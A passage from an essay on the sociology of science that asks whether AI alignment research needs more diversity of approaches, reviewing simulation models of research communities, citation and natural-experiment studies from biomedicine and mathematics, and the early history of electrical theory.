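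A high score could also reflect what Masterman called premature normal science. People who follow a fashion use the same terms and cite the same papers while it lasts. At the height of interest in sparse autoencoders, interpretability abstracts would probably have scored well on consensus, despite open questions about the autoencoders' features. Low scores within every group would be more informative, because people who learn from the same solved problems almost inevitably describe their work in the same words.

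## Mathematical models of when diversity helps a research community

Vocabulary and citations may show how much researchers in a field agree, but not whether more agreement would be good for the field. Philosophers and economists have studied that question with mathematical models, usually computer simulations in which artificial scientists try methods, share results and change their minds. The modeller knows which method is better and can run the same community thousands of times to count how often it finds that method, which is impossible with a real field because it develops only once. Many lessons about diversity rest on these models, so their assumptions about the state of the field matter.

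### Four researchers and a lost treatment

The philosopher Kevin Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), imagines four medical researchers who can use either an old treatment, whose success rate they know, or a new one that may be better or worse. Their probabilities that the new treatment is better are 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each uses the treatment they think is better, so only the last two try the new one. Suppose the new treatment is better, but both get slightly discouraging results. Such a result has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse.

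By Bayes's rule, each discouraging result multiplies the odds in favour of the new treatment by 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds. The most optimistic researcher starts with odds of 0.66 to 0.34 and, after hearing both results, gives the new treatment only a 0.46 probability of being better. The other three give it an even lower probability. All four now use the old treatment, so they learn nothing more about the new one and never return to the better treatment. The probability of two discouraging results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16.

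Without the colleague's result, the optimist would have lowered his or her estimate only to about 0.56 and kept using the new treatment. Later results could then have corrected the error. All four researchers reason correctly from the evidence they have, but they stop testing too early because they share all of it.

Zollman studied larger groups with a model by two economists, Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal, in which each scientist sees only the results of those they are directly linked to. He compared three networks: a cycle, in which each scientist is linked to two others; a wheel, which is a cycle with one scientist also linked to all the others; and a complete network, in which all the scientists are linked to each other. The scientists began with random beliefs, and a run ended when all of them had gone back to the old method or all were more than 99.99 per cent sure that the new one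 was better. Over 10,000 runs for each network, the cycle found the better method most often, followed by the wheel and then the complete network. But when the complete network succeeded, it was much faster than the other two.

When Zollman examined every possible network of six scientists, the best predictor of success was the proportion of possible links that existed, and networks with fewer links did better. How unequally the links were distributed made no difference, which counts against reading the wheel as a warning about one prominent scientist whose bad luck misleads everyone. On this model, a famous alignment laboratory would do harm only by adding links, and a field in which everybody read everybody else would be worse.

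### When less communication stops helping

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O’Connor, 2017) repeated the simulations with a wider range of parameter values. In the original simulations, the old method succeeded 50 per cent of the time and the new one 50.1 per cent, and each scientist carried out 1,000 trials per round. With so small a difference, 1,000 trials provide very little evidence about which method is better, because the new method will succeed fewer than 500 times in about 46 per cent of such batches. If its success rate were 52.5 per cent, that would happen in only about 5 per cent of them.

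With ten scientists and 1,000 trials per round, the cycle, which has fewer links, was less than 2 percentage points more reliable than the complete network when the new method succeeded 51 per cent of the time. Rosenstock and colleagues found no difference from 52.5 per cent upwards. The benefit of fewer links also shrank as communities grew. With 100 scientists and the original success rates, the complete network found the better method in 99.12 per cent of runs and the cycle found it in every run, but the complete network took an average of 20 rounds and the cycle 1,977. Smaller batches of trials made the benefit larger, because the scientists updated their beliefs more often and so met more short runs of misleading results. The total evidence they needed to reach agreement was about the same whatever the size of the batch.

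Less communication therefore helps only when there are few researchers, small batches of data and methods of nearly equal merit. Limiting communication never made the simulated communities less reliable, but when learning was easy it only slowed them down. This fits the finding that Anthropic's research agents, which could run many quick experiments with clear scores, gained nothing from starting with different human ideas. Conceptual alignment research looks more like the difficult case, since few people do it and each result provides little evidence. But classifying it this way with any confidence would require defining what counts as a trial and as a success.

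Rosenstock and colleagues are cautious because nobody knows which real communities resemble which model. They also point out that the advice is odd, because it means withholding data from scientists exactly when good data are scarce. They suggest other ways to prevent a community from settling too early, such as having some scientists keep investigating both methods, or agreeing on how much data to collect before judging a theory. In a related model from 2016, scientists sometimes try the method they think is worse, and when they do this often enough, the complete network outperforms the cycle. A funder could therefore pay a few people to persist with an unpopular approach while everyone continued to read everything.

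Persistence can also prevent agreement. In a later version of Zollman's model, extreme initial beliefs also kept scientists using a diversity of methods, but if those scientists were isolated too, they could remain divided indefinitely. *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor, 2022) makes the general point that whatever keeps scientists diverse can do harm by delaying agreement on a successful theory. These models therefore support diversity that ends once the evidence is good enough, on the assumption that scientists will be able to recognise when it is.

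The usual historical example of a research community harmed by sharing results too freely is weaker than it looks. In 1954 an American gastroenterologist reported finding no bacteria living in stomach biopsies from more than 1,000 patients. According to the familiar story, this widely read result made doctors abandon the correct idea that bacteria cause most peptic ulcers, and they took about 30 years to return to it. But medical writing from the preceding decade suggests that doctors had already lost interest in the idea, so the 1954 report may not be why they abandoned it.

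### A simplified example of pooled and separate trials

This example is much simpler than Zollman's model, as it has a single round of trials and no prior beliefs. Suppose a new method really succeeds 60 per cent of the time, and an old one is known to succeed 50 per cent of the time. Researchers drop the new method if it succeeds in fewer than half of the trials they see.

If everyone relies on one shared set of ten trials, they all drop the better method when it gives four or fewer successes. The probability of that is

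Σ (k = 0 to 4) C(10, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(10−k) ≈ 0.17

where C(10, k) is the number of ways in which k of the ten trials can succeed. Now suppose that five groups each run ten trials and do not share them. All five drop the method only if all five are unlucky, and the probability of that is 0.17 to the fifth power, or about 0.0001.

That comparison overstates the benefit of separation, because the five groups have fifty trials between them rather than ten. If they pooled their fifty trials, the probability that everyone would drop the better method would be about 0.06. Most of the remaining difference, from 0.06 to 0.0001, arises because separate groups abandon the method completely only if all five drop it. Separation does not make any single group a better judge, and there is a 60 per cent chance that at least one of the five drops the better method.

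The same requirement of unanimity protects bad methods. If the new method really succeeds only 40 per cent of the time, pooled data will usually show that it is bad, but at least one of the separate groups will probably get good enough results by luck to keep using it.

| How researchers use the trials | Chance that everyone drops a better method (60%) | Chance that someone keeps a worse method (40%) |
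|---|---|---|
| One shared set of 10 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| One shared set of 50 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Five separate sets of 10 | 0.0001 | 0.90 |

Separation is therefore a good policy when losing the right method would be much worse than wasting effort on a wrong one. Many alignment researchers would say this describes their field. But the groups must eventually pool their results to find out which of the surviving methods is right.

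Pooling becomes much harder if the groups disagree about what counts as a success. Suppose the methods are meant to stop a model from misbehaving. Some groups count a trial as a success if the misbehaviour stops, while others also require that researchers can explain why. The new method stops the misbehaviour in 60 per cent of trials, but researchers can explain why in only 40 per cent. The old method is well understood and succeeds in 50 per cent of trials by either standard.

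If three groups count every fix and two count only explained fixes, they can expect to report 18 successes in 30 trials and 8 in 20, respectively. The combined rate is 26 out of 50, or 52 per cent, and the new method seems better than the old. If one of the three groups switches to counting only explained fixes, the expected total becomes 12 out of 20 plus 12 out of 30, or 48 per cent, and the new method seems worse. The combined figure depends on how many groups use each definition of success, even when the method stays the same, so it doesn't measure the method's success rate under either definition.

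The groups could repair part of the damage by publishing full records, so that each could score the others' trials by its own standard. Every group would then see about 30 fixes in 50 trials, 20 of which researchers could explain. But the first school would still prefer the new method and the second the old one, and further data would make both more confident. In Zollman's model, variety lasts only as long as the evidence is misleading or incomplete. Here it would last forever, however much the groups communicated.

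### Searching a landscape of approaches

Zollman's scientists choose between two methods that everyone already knows about. In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg and Muldoon (2009) modelled scientists exploring a landscape of possible approaches to one research topic. Each point is an approach, combining a question, instruments and techniques, a way of analysing data and some background theories. The height of the point is the significance of what a scientist would learn by taking that approach. The simulations used a grid of 101 by 101 squares, with two hills on otherwise flat ground. Scientists began on the flat part without knowing where the hills were.

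Weisberg and Muldoon compared three ways of searching. Control scientists ignored everyone else and went uphill when they could. Followers preferred approaches that others had already tried, while mavericks avoided them. Mavericks greatly outperformed the other two, and adding some to a population of followers seemed to lead the followers to discover more. Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that a mixture of followers and mavericks would be ideal in many areas of research. The result appealed to people who want science funders to take more risks.

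Much of it came from programming errors. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, inspected the original code. A follower was supposed to move to a previously visited square only if that square was more significant than its own, but the program also let it move if the two were equally significant. A follower alone on flat ground would therefore take one step, return to the square it had just left because that square now counted as visited, and continue going back and forth. The controls had a different fault that made them stand still 98 per cent of the time on flat ground.

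With the errors corrected, groups of ten controls found both hills in every run, whereas groups of ten mavericks found both in 75 per cent of runs. Alexander and colleagues also recorded the discoveries of followers and mavericks separately. A hundred followers alone explored 23 per cent of the significant ground in 1,000 steps. When 50 mavericks joined them, the followers explored 21 per cent, so the mixed community did better only because of the mavericks' own discoveries. *Epistemic Landscapes Reloaded* (2018) reports that the original results can be reproduced in another programming language, but that small changes in the scientists' rules of behaviour can affect the results a great deal. Reproducing the results shows that they follow from the rules in the program, but not that those rules are a reasonable picture of a scientist who follows others.

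The idea that some scientists should lead and others follow may still be right. Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, attributes the original model's preference for mavericks to implausible assumptions, and offers another landscape model in which dividing the work between the two types does help. It helps only if scientists are flexible enough about changing topic and know enough about work unlike their own. The more flexible and better informed they are, the more they gain. This is almost the reverse of the advice people take from Zollman, but the two results are compatible because Zollman's concerns choosing between two known methods and Thoma's concerns looking for new ones. For alignment, Thoma's result suggests that schools gain little from their variety if they do not read one another's work.

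The benefit of copying other scientists also depends on the shape of the landscape. Alexander and colleagues represented a scientist as a list of statements, each of which the scientist believes or rejects. The value of each belief can depend on K others, with K chosen by the modeller, so the same belief may be useful to one scientist and harmful to another. Whenever one scientist found an improvement, all the others copied it. When the value of each combination of beliefs was random, copying made no difference to how well the scientists did in the end, because a change that suited one set of beliefs often did not suit another. When the values followed a regular pattern, copying helped a lot. With 96 statements and K = 8, it reduced the average number of steps from about 995 to 253.

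Schools of alignment research could be in either position. If interpretability researchers find a better way to train a sparse autoencoder, other interpretability researchers can use it at once, because they share most of the assumptions that make it useful. Someone in agent foundations may have no use for it. Alexander and colleagues doubt that anyone can know the shape of a real research landscape in advance, so they also doubt that anyone can use such models to tell whether a given field should diversify.

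Comparing diversity with expertise raises a similar difficulty. In a 2004 model by Lu Hong and Scott Page, a diverse group of problem solvers can outperform a group of the best individual solvers. Grim and colleagues reported in 2019 that the value of diversity relative to expertise depends on how hard it is to search for solutions to the problem. To apply this to alignment, a planner would have to know how hard alignment is, and the schools disagree about that too.

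### What the models take as given

All these models give the community a fixed problem and a fixed measure of success. In Zollman's model, everyone knows how well the old method works and which success rates are possible for the new one. He notes that this is a strong assumption, and says he reached similar conclusions with a model that relaxes it. But in both kinds of model, everyone agrees on what counts as a success. He writes that the model applies to scientists who want the most effective theory "(however effectiveness is defined)", so it assumes that they have already settled on a definition.

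Weisberg and Muldoon's model requires scientists working on a topic to make the same or nearly the same judgements about significance. Weisberg and Muldoon call this an idealisation and suggest that later models could let judgements vary between scientists. They also limit the model to fairly narrow topics, about as broad as the subject of a specialised conference or an advanced monograph. Research on sparse autoencoders would qualify, but alignment as a whole is too broad, so a result about the best mixture of scientists on one landscape is of little help in deciding how to divide money between agent foundations and experiments on language models.

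Models in which researchers must find their concepts or agree on a measure seem to be rare. Hong and Page's model comes closest to including the search for concepts. As Alexander and colleagues describe it, the agents search differently, represent the problem differently, and have their own languages for the points in the space, much like schools with different vocabularies. But the agents are all looking for the high points of the same function, so they can tell at once whose answer is better, whatever language it is in, which the early schools of optics could not do. More recent work has mostly kept to questions about belief. Zollman (2025) defines network epistemology, the field that grew out of these models, as the study of how the structure of a social network influences the way people acquire, pass on and abandon beliefs. This definition does not cover how people acquire the concepts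 in which they state those beliefs.

The models can still help decide whether a field without agreed concepts needs more variety, or has enough variety but lacks common standards. Hong and Page's model supports the first view, but only for people who already share a measure of success. Zollman's supports it under the same condition, and only where learning is difficult. Thoma's fits the second view better, because in it variety is of little use to scientists who cannot learn from different kinds of work, and schools without common standards probably cannot do so.

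In the simplified example, the probability of losing the better method depends heavily on the number of independent groups. It is 0.17 with one group, about 0.03 with two, 0.005 with three and 0.00002 with six. If alignment's schools mostly repeat one argument in different words, they count as one group, and funding a different approach would be very valuable. If five of them already cover different possibilities, a sixth adds almost nothing, and the money would probably be better spent on a way of comparing their results.

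But a common standard can mislead the whole community if it measures the wrong thing. Suppose all five groups in the example agree to count every fix, whether or not they can explain it. They can now pool their fifty trials, and they will keep the new method with a probability of about 0.94. With a few hundred trials, they will almost certainly keep it. If only explained fixes turn out to still work on more capable models, the groups will have agreed on the worse method, and every additional trial will have made them more confident in it. Keeping the groups apart would not reveal the mistake, because they would all be counting the same thing. A group that had gone on counting only explained fixes might have noticed the mistake.

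## Publication records and natural experiments from established fields

In a simulation, the modeller chooses the problem and the measure of success. Real research communities may have neither, so people who advise funders on diversity also use publication records, which cover millions of papers, and natural experiments, in which an event unrelated to a field's science, such as a death or a political collapse, changes the field. The best-known studies come from biomedicine, mathematics and other fields with their own journals and settled vocabularies. Applying their lessons to alignment requires knowing whether the effects would be the same in a less mature field, and whether the researchers' measurements would mean anything where schools disagree about what counts as a result.

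### Large fields and a fixed canon

*Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. (This is James Evans, not the Evans who led the vocabulary study of eight disciplines.) The papers date from 1960 to 2014, according to Axios' *New ideas are struggling to emerge from the sea of science* (2021), which also describes the theory behind the study. In this theory, scientists who face more papers than they can read make sense of a new one by relating it to work they already know. If new ideas arrive too fast, they compete for attention and none gets enough to become established.

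Chu and Evans found that when a field publishes many papers a year, citations go disproportionately to papers that are already well cited, and the list of most-cited papers hardly changes. A new paper has little chance of joining that list, and the few that join it rise quickly rather than gradually. New papers also become less likely to disrupt earlier work. Chu and Evans call this an ossified canon and suggest that it may be slowing progress in large fields. This suggests that a growing field should fund people to work outside its canon.

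To measure how fixed a canon is, Chu and Evans took a subject's 50 most-cited articles and calculated the rank correlation between one year's order and the next:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the number of places an article moves and n is 50. The correlation is 1 if no article moves and close to 0 if the new order is unrelated to the old one. A correlation of 0.91 corresponds to a typical move of about six places.

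Chu and Evans discuss another explanation for the pattern in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*. A small, new field may try various lines of inquiry until its members settle on a fruitful canon, which then supports the field's growth. In that case, the passage of time would explain both the larger number of papers and the fixed list, and the fixed list would be a sign of success. They write that their analyses "cannot rule out this explanation directly".

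They did test whether size still matters when time is taken into account. Their equation was

ρ = 0.091 × log₁₀(papers per year) + 0.006 × year + a constant for each subject

A tenfold increase in yearly papers raises the correlation by about 0.09, and 15 more years have about the same effect. Replacing the steady yearly trend with a separate adjustment for each calendar year left the effect of size almost unchanged, at 0.090. Field size also does not always rise with time. In biochemistry and molecular biology the correlation between the two was only 0.32, and the list of top papers still changed less when the field was larger.

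This is good evidence that size matters as well as time, but it does not show that size matters equally at every stage of a field's development. The equation adds the two effects, so by construction tenfold growth has the same effect on a subject in its second decade as on one in its tenth. A subject's age is also not the same as its maturity, because a subject can grow old without its members agreeing on basic concepts. The effects of size and time could not be separated using alignment's own record, because the field has been growing for most of its short life.

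Chu and Evans also reply on theoretical grounds, doubting that any first canon could be a sufficient basis for exploring a field for many decades. That seems right for chemistry or electrical engineering, but it does not help with a field like alignment, where most experiments on large language models are less than ten years old. Members of such a young field may benefit from settling on a canon, and a planner who broke it up to increase diversity could delay the agreement the field needs.

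Chu and Evans tested whether scientists who trained when a field was small keep reading and citing widely after it grows. They followed the same authors over time in electrical and electronic engineering, the largest field in their data. When the field's yearly output was ten times larger, an author's citations were about 2 percentage points more likely to go to the top 0.1 per cent of papers. The size of the field when the author first published had an effect 16 to 30 times smaller than its current size. If alignment is similar, its early members cannot be relied on to keep the older conceptual arguments in use.

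It is still unclear whether a fixed canon is bad. In the vocabulary study, stable central terms counted as a sign that a discipline had a paradigm, but Chu and Evans see similar stability in citations as a sign of stagnation. The correlation would be the same whether a list of 50 papers that everybody cites contained what Kuhn called exemplars or famous papers that people cite out of habit without having learned anything from them.

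### Cautious choices in a network of molecules

*Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery* (Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues, 2015) provides the most direct evidence that the best research strategy changes over time. It treats biomedical knowledge as a network in which each molecule is a point, and two molecules are linked once they appear in the same document (UChicago Medicine, *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds*, 2015). A research problem is a possible link that nobody has reported yet, and reporting it is a discovery.

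Scientists in the model choose among these problems by the importance of the molecules and the difficulty of the problem. A molecule is important if it already has many links, and a problem is difficult if it takes many steps to get from one molecule to the other along existing links. Rzhetsky and colleagues used millions of articles published over 30 years to work out which preferences would best account for the problems that scientists had actually chosen. Scientists mostly stayed close to central, important molecules.

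They then simulated other strategies on a sample of the network and compared how efficiently each one uncovered the links. The cautious strategy that scientists used was efficient when the network was new, but for a mature network, much better strategies involved more risk and less repetition. Publishing failed experiments also helped.

A small invented network shows how a cautious research strategy can be good at first and bad later. Suppose there are ten molecules, which make 45 possible pairs. One central molecule interacts with all nine of the others, and six of the remaining 36 pairs also interact. Researchers who test only pairs that include the central molecule make nine discoveries in nine experiments, while those who pick from all 45 pairs at random can expect three. If the first group then keeps to the central molecule, it has nothing left to find, but testing the other 36 pairs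 would succeed about once in six attempts.

The same network shows why failures are worth publishing. Finding its last six links takes about 32 experiments on average if researchers report every failure, because nobody repeats one. If they report only successes, the average rises to about 80, because they keep testing pairs that others have already ruled out.

Scientists who need to publish regularly may have good personal reasons to avoid projects that are likely to fail. Rzhetsky and colleagues say that conservative strategies probably serve scientific careers even though they slow science down, "especially in mature fields". UChicago Medicine quotes Evans, one of the researchers, on two remedies. Funders could reward whole groups, as Bell Labs once did, or fund people independently of projects, so that each scientist could combine safe and risky work.

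The result favors more caution in a new network than in a mature one. In the model, a network is new when scientists have found few of its links and mature when they have found most of them. In both cases they agree on what a molecule is and on what it takes to link two of them. Kuhn's early schools of optics did not have that kind of agreement, so the finding about initial exploration does not apply to them. Even if alignment is young, then, the finding does not by itself imply that its researchers should build on the ideas that already have the most support.

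Biochemistry suits this kind of analysis unusually well because, as Ball points out in *Scientists are playing it too safe when choosing topics for investigation*, its topics can be represented, crudely, by the molecules that scientists study. Alignment has no obvious equivalent. An agent-foundations researcher might propose concepts such as goals and agency, and an interpretability researcher might propose features, though others doubt that features exist. Cautious biochemists who work near a well-connected molecule may waste time on minor results, but the molecule certainly exists. Cautious alignment researchers also risk adding results to a well-connected concept that turns out to be a mistake.

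The result is more useful for the parts of alignment where people agree on what the objects are. For the ten well-characterised faults that Anthropic's research agents worked on, one could draw a network linking each training method to the faults it reliably reduces. Few of these links are known, so it makes sense to start with methods that have worked before, as the agents did on sycophancy. As people use up the obvious combinations, unusual ones should become more worth trying. The model would also be a reason to publish the methods that failed.

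A parallel study shows that a field's main subjects can change even when individual scientists prefer familiar ones. *On the Growth of Scientific Knowledge* (He and Zhang, 2009) tracks three decades of discoveries about interactions between the genes and proteins of baker's yeast. Scientists preferred familiar subjects to new ones, which slowed innovation, yet the most-studied genes and proteins changed much more over time than chance would predict. Smaller teams also made more discoveries per researcher. However, yeast biologists, like the biochemists, never had to argue about whether the things they studied existed.

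### Outsiders after the death of an eminent scientist

Publication records alone rarely show cause and effect, since a field that looks closed may have run out of good problems. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, treating the deaths as a natural experiment. For each paper that one of these scientists had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life, the three researchers collected the most closely related articles in PubMed, an index of biomedical literature, and treated the collection as a subfield. The resulting 3,076 subfields had an average of about 76 articles each at the time of the death.

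They compared these with 31,142 subfields of eminent scientists who had not died. They found the comparison subfields using papers from the same journals and years, with similar numbers of authors and citations. The two groups of subfields followed similar paths before the deaths, so a later difference probably resulted from the deaths.

After a scientist died, their former collaborators published 20.7 per cent fewer papers in the subfield than they otherwise would have. Scientists who had never collaborated with the deceased published 8.6 per cent more. Total output rose by about 5 per cent, an increase that could be due to chance. Grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) also fell for former collaborators and rose for non-collaborators.

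The additional papers were good, judging by citations. The number of papers by non-collaborators in the most-cited 1 per cent rose by about 38 per cent, while the number in the bottom quarter did not rise. Newcomers to the subfield, not established rivals of the scientists who had died, wrote most of the additional papers. They worked on the subfield's mainstream questions but used more recent ideas, many of them from elsewhere. All the growth came from papers that cited no earlier work in the subfield. Azoulay and colleagues describe many small changes in which new ideas became prominent without necessarily replacing old ones, and do not think the newcomers overturned earlier work.

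Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders more likely stayed away because they did not want to challenge a leading figure than because the eminent scientists controlled money or journals. Only three of the 452 scientists sat on NIH funding panels in their last five years, and another three edited journals. Entry rose by about 13 per cent after the deaths of the more highly cited scientists, but by only 4 per cent after those of the others. In Zollman's simulations the danger came from shared results, whereas here a leading figure reduces variety just by being present. The same may happen in alignment, where Shimi remarks that schools are often attached to one person or laboratory.

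This study comes closest to testing maturity when it examines subfield coherence. Azoulay and colleagues measured how closely related a subfield's articles were, how often those articles cited one another, and how often two scientists who had each worked with a third had also worked together. They split the subfields of the more highly cited scientists at the median of each measure.

| Measure of coherence | Rise in outsiders' papers, less coherent half | Rise in outsiders' papers, more coherent half |
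|---|---|---|
| Closely related topics | 22% | 7% |
| Citations within the subfield | 17% | 10% |
| Tight collaboration network | 14% | 7% |

Outsiders entered the less coherent subfields more readily on all three measures, but Azoulay and colleagues say the differences are not statistically significant. They also warn that these are correlations, since a subfield's coherence is not random with respect to its growth, even if the deaths may be.

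Coherence is a plausible proxy for a field's maturity. In *Phylomemetic Patterns in Science Evolution*, Chavalarias and Cointet (2013) used digital libraries to reconstruct how scientific fields descend from one another, and found that a typical field becomes more cohesive after it emerges. If low coherence means an early stage, the table suggests that younger subfields are easier to enter, and that a funder who wants outsiders in alignment should bring them in before its schools of thought become harder to enter.

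But even the less coherent subfields in this study belonged to a very settled science. Azoulay and colleagues say biomedicine has been in a state of normal science since its researchers accepted the "central dogma" of molecular biology, which describes how information passes from genes to proteins. On average, only 5 per cent of the references in a subfield's articles were to other articles in the subfield, so even the most self-contained subfields relied mainly on a much larger literature, which newcomers already knew. Azoulay and colleagues could trace an author's earlier work in a subfield only for faculty members at US medical schools and people with NIH grants, so an outsider was typically another biomedical scientist with the same training. The equivalent in alignment would be a specialist in jailbreaks who moves to research on sycophancy. A philosopher who joins an interpretability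 team, or an engineer who takes up agent foundations, has much more to learn.

The method for drawing subfield boundaries also depends on agreement about terms. It relies heavily on Medical Subject Headings, a fixed list of terms that professional indexers use to label every article. Alignment has no such list, and making one would require settling some of the disputes that lead people to call the field preparadigmatic, such as whether "mixed selectivity" and "polysemantic neurons" should have one heading or two, and how many headings "alignment" itself needs.

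The study also gives only qualified support for removing barriers. The newcomers' total output did not rise, so at least some of their new papers replaced papers they would have written in other subfields. Azoulay and colleagues also suggest that gatekeeping may be useful when a field is just beginning, because shared assumptions and methods let people build on one another's work. If so, new and established fields would need opposite policies. They offer the idea only as a possibility, since they studied no new fields.

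*Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?* (2025) describes the evidence as mixed for the general idea, often attributed to the physicist Max Planck, that science has to wait for its leaders to die. Geologists adopted plate tectonics without a change of generation, and older scholars were keener on it than younger ones, arguably because they had secure jobs. (The paper also says that the deaths in the 2019 study led subfields to collapse, but only the collaborators' output fell.) Azoulay and colleagues themselves point out that earlier tests gave little support to the claim that established scientists resist revolutionary ideas. They expected personal influence to matter more within normal science, where new theories are not so successful that scientists have to accept them. If alignment still lacks a first paradigm, the change it needs may be more like the adoption of plate tectonics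 than like the changes they measured.

### Specialists, generalists and the pace of change

A funder also has to choose between people who know one area deeply and people who know several. Earlier researchers disagreed about which group does more creative work. Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili (2019), in *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier*, argue that those researchers had generalised from settings that differed in how fast new knowledge was appearing.

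In their account, new ideas are mostly combinations of existing knowledge. Where little new knowledge appears, specialists gradually run out of good combinations within their area. They can also become stuck in familiar methods. In a 1942 experiment, people solved five problems that all yielded to one laborious method, then received others that also had a much easier solution. Nobody found the easier solution without a warning to be careful, while more than 60 per cent of those who were warned did. Generalists are less prone to getting stuck because they can bring in ideas from elsewhere, and a slow field gives them time to keep up.

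Teodoridis and colleagues expected specialists to do better relative to generalists whenever a field speeds up, because new knowledge then provides plenty to combine within the field. Specialists can see what a new result makes possible, while generalists struggle to follow several subjects at once.

The collapse of the Soviet Union unexpectedly sped up some areas of theoretical mathematics more than others, which allowed researchers to compare specialists and generalists in areas that had changed by different amounts. Generalists performed best where the pace was slower, and specialists gained the advantage where it increased. Other mathematicians also sought out specialists as collaborators in faster areas and generalists in slower ones.

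Teodoridis and colleagues studied pace, which is different from maturity. Some areas of mathematics sped up suddenly, even though the field is old and its standards of proof are about as settled as any in science. Alignment is changing quickly while its basic concepts remain in dispute, and the experiment includes no comparable case. It therefore doesn't show that alignment should hire specialists because it moves fast.

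Standards also affect how much specialists gain from a fast pace. A mathematician can check the proof of an unfamiliar theorem and then build on the result, whoever wrote it. In alignment, a specialist from one school may have no use for a new result from another because they think it answers the wrong question. A fast pace also helps specialists only if new knowledge lasts long enough to be combined, and many of alignment's new models and benchmarks do not last that long.

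The finding also concerns individuals, and a field made up entirely of specialists can still be very varied if they specialise in different things. But such a field has a drawback if scientists need to know about research unlike their own, as in Thoma's simulations, because a fast pace makes that breadth harder to maintain. Alignment might need both specialists who keep up with each line of work and a few generalists who can judge how useful one school's results are to another.

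Young fields may get some variety in their members' backgrounds without anyone planning it. *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields* (2022), an analysis of 1.5 million preprints, found that small teams of early-career researchers from dissimilar backgrounds were typical of a field's early stages. The young and recently arrived respondents to AE Studio's survey fit that description. But this kind of comparison shows only who joins new fields, not whether varied backgrounds helped those fields do well or whether people from many backgrounds go wherever a new subject looks promising.

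### What citations mean when schools ignore one another

Two of these studies rely on citations as a sign of success or influence. This is reasonable, if imperfect, in biomedicine, where most scientists who might use a result can find and understand it, and will cite it if they use it. A heavily cited biomedical paper has therefore probably been useful to many people. In a field divided into schools of thought that do not read one another, a paper's citation count depends largely on the size of its school.

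Suppose that school A publishes 900 papers a year, school B publishes 100, and neither cites the other. If half of each school's papers cite its own founding work, A's founding work gets 450 citations a year and B's gets 50. A minor paper that only 6 per cent of A's papers cite gets 54, so it ranks above B's founding work by citation count.

Now suppose school B grows to 1,000 papers a year and A stays the same size. B's founding work gets 500 citations and becomes the most cited. By Chu and Evans's measure, the canon has changed, although nobody in either school has changed their mind. If both schools instead grow at the same rate, the list of top papers stays fixed, which would look like a single ossified canon when there are two canons whose followers ignore each other.

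Dividing each paper's citations by the size of its school would correct this, since both founding works would then score 50 per cent. But somebody would first have to decide which papers belong to which school. Citation clusters would be one guide, and they would separate the schools in this example perfectly, though real schools overlap. A paper on deceptive behaviour in language models, for example, could belong to evaluation research, interpretability or a conceptual tradition whose members predicted such behaviour before the models existed.

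The results of Azoulay and colleagues are open to a similar problem. The researchers ranked each paper against all biomedical papers from the same year, so the outsiders' success does not depend on the opinion of one small group. But if many machine-learning researchers moved into alignment and cited mainly one another, their papers would also become highly cited, while older schools might still think the newcomers had changed the subject. The citation record would look like rejuvenation, and readers would need some view of what alignment requires to tell whether the field had been rejuvenated.

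Measures of disruption can mislead for the same reason. If later interpretability papers cite the first paper to apply sparse dictionary learning to language models but not the neuroscience the method came from, that paper will count as highly disruptive. This could happen simply because its readers did not know the earlier literature.

Missing citations can also be a sign of missed or delayed discoveries. *The speed of information propagation in the scientific network distorts biomedical research* (2022) models discovery as the joining of two known facts. If one paper links A to B and another links B to C, a researcher may then link A to C. The probability of this falls exponentially with the citation distance between the first two papers. The delay before interpretability researchers connected polysemantic neurons with mixed selectivity could be an example. On this evidence, schools that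 ignore one another benefit less from their different approaches.

However, the model requires B to be the same thing in both papers. That is easy to establish for a protein, but two schools may use "goal", "feature" or "deception" to mean different things, and connecting their results would then produce a mistake. If two schools rarely cite each other, they could therefore be missing useful work, or they could have correctly judged it irrelevant.

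It would be better to look for cases in which one school uses another's result and finds that it passes the borrowing school's own tests. Citations could help to find candidates, but someone would have to read the papers, since researchers also cite work to dismiss it. Alignment is small enough for this to be feasible. A few such cases would be better evidence of whether its schools benefit from one another than a count of all their citations, because each borrowing school would have judged the result by standards it already accepted.

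## Histories of fields that had not agreed on basic concepts

These publication studies covered fields that had already settled most of their basic terms. To learn how variety affects a field at an earlier stage, we have to look at histories of fields whose members still disagreed about fundamentals. Researchers in eighteenth-century electricity and twentieth-century artificial intelligence reached some agreement, by very different routes, while those in consciousness science and organisation research have not.

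### Electricity before and after Franklin

According to Kuhn, there were almost as many views about the nature of electricity in the first half of the eighteenth century as there were important experimenters. He grouped the experimenters by the effects they thought basic. One group started from attraction and the way rubbing produces electricity, and explained repulsion as a kind of mechanical rebound. Another treated attraction and repulsion as equally basic. A third started from conduction, which Stephen Gray discovered in 1729, and thought of electricity as a fluid that could run through some materials. All three groups still drew on the mechanical philosophy of the day, which explained nature by particles in motion.

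Charles Dufay, working in Paris in the 1730s, developed the concept of two electricities, one of the most important of the period, without a theory that predicted it. He rubbed, warmed and touched many materials and looked for rules. One rule was that an electrified body attracts a light object until they touch, and then repels it. Dufay let a glass tube repel a piece of gold leaf and expected any other electrified body to repel it too, but the leaf flew towards a rubbed piece of copal, a resin. After trying more materials, he concluded that one kind of electricity was typical of glass and the other of resins. Bodies with the same kind repel each other, and bodies with different kinds attract.

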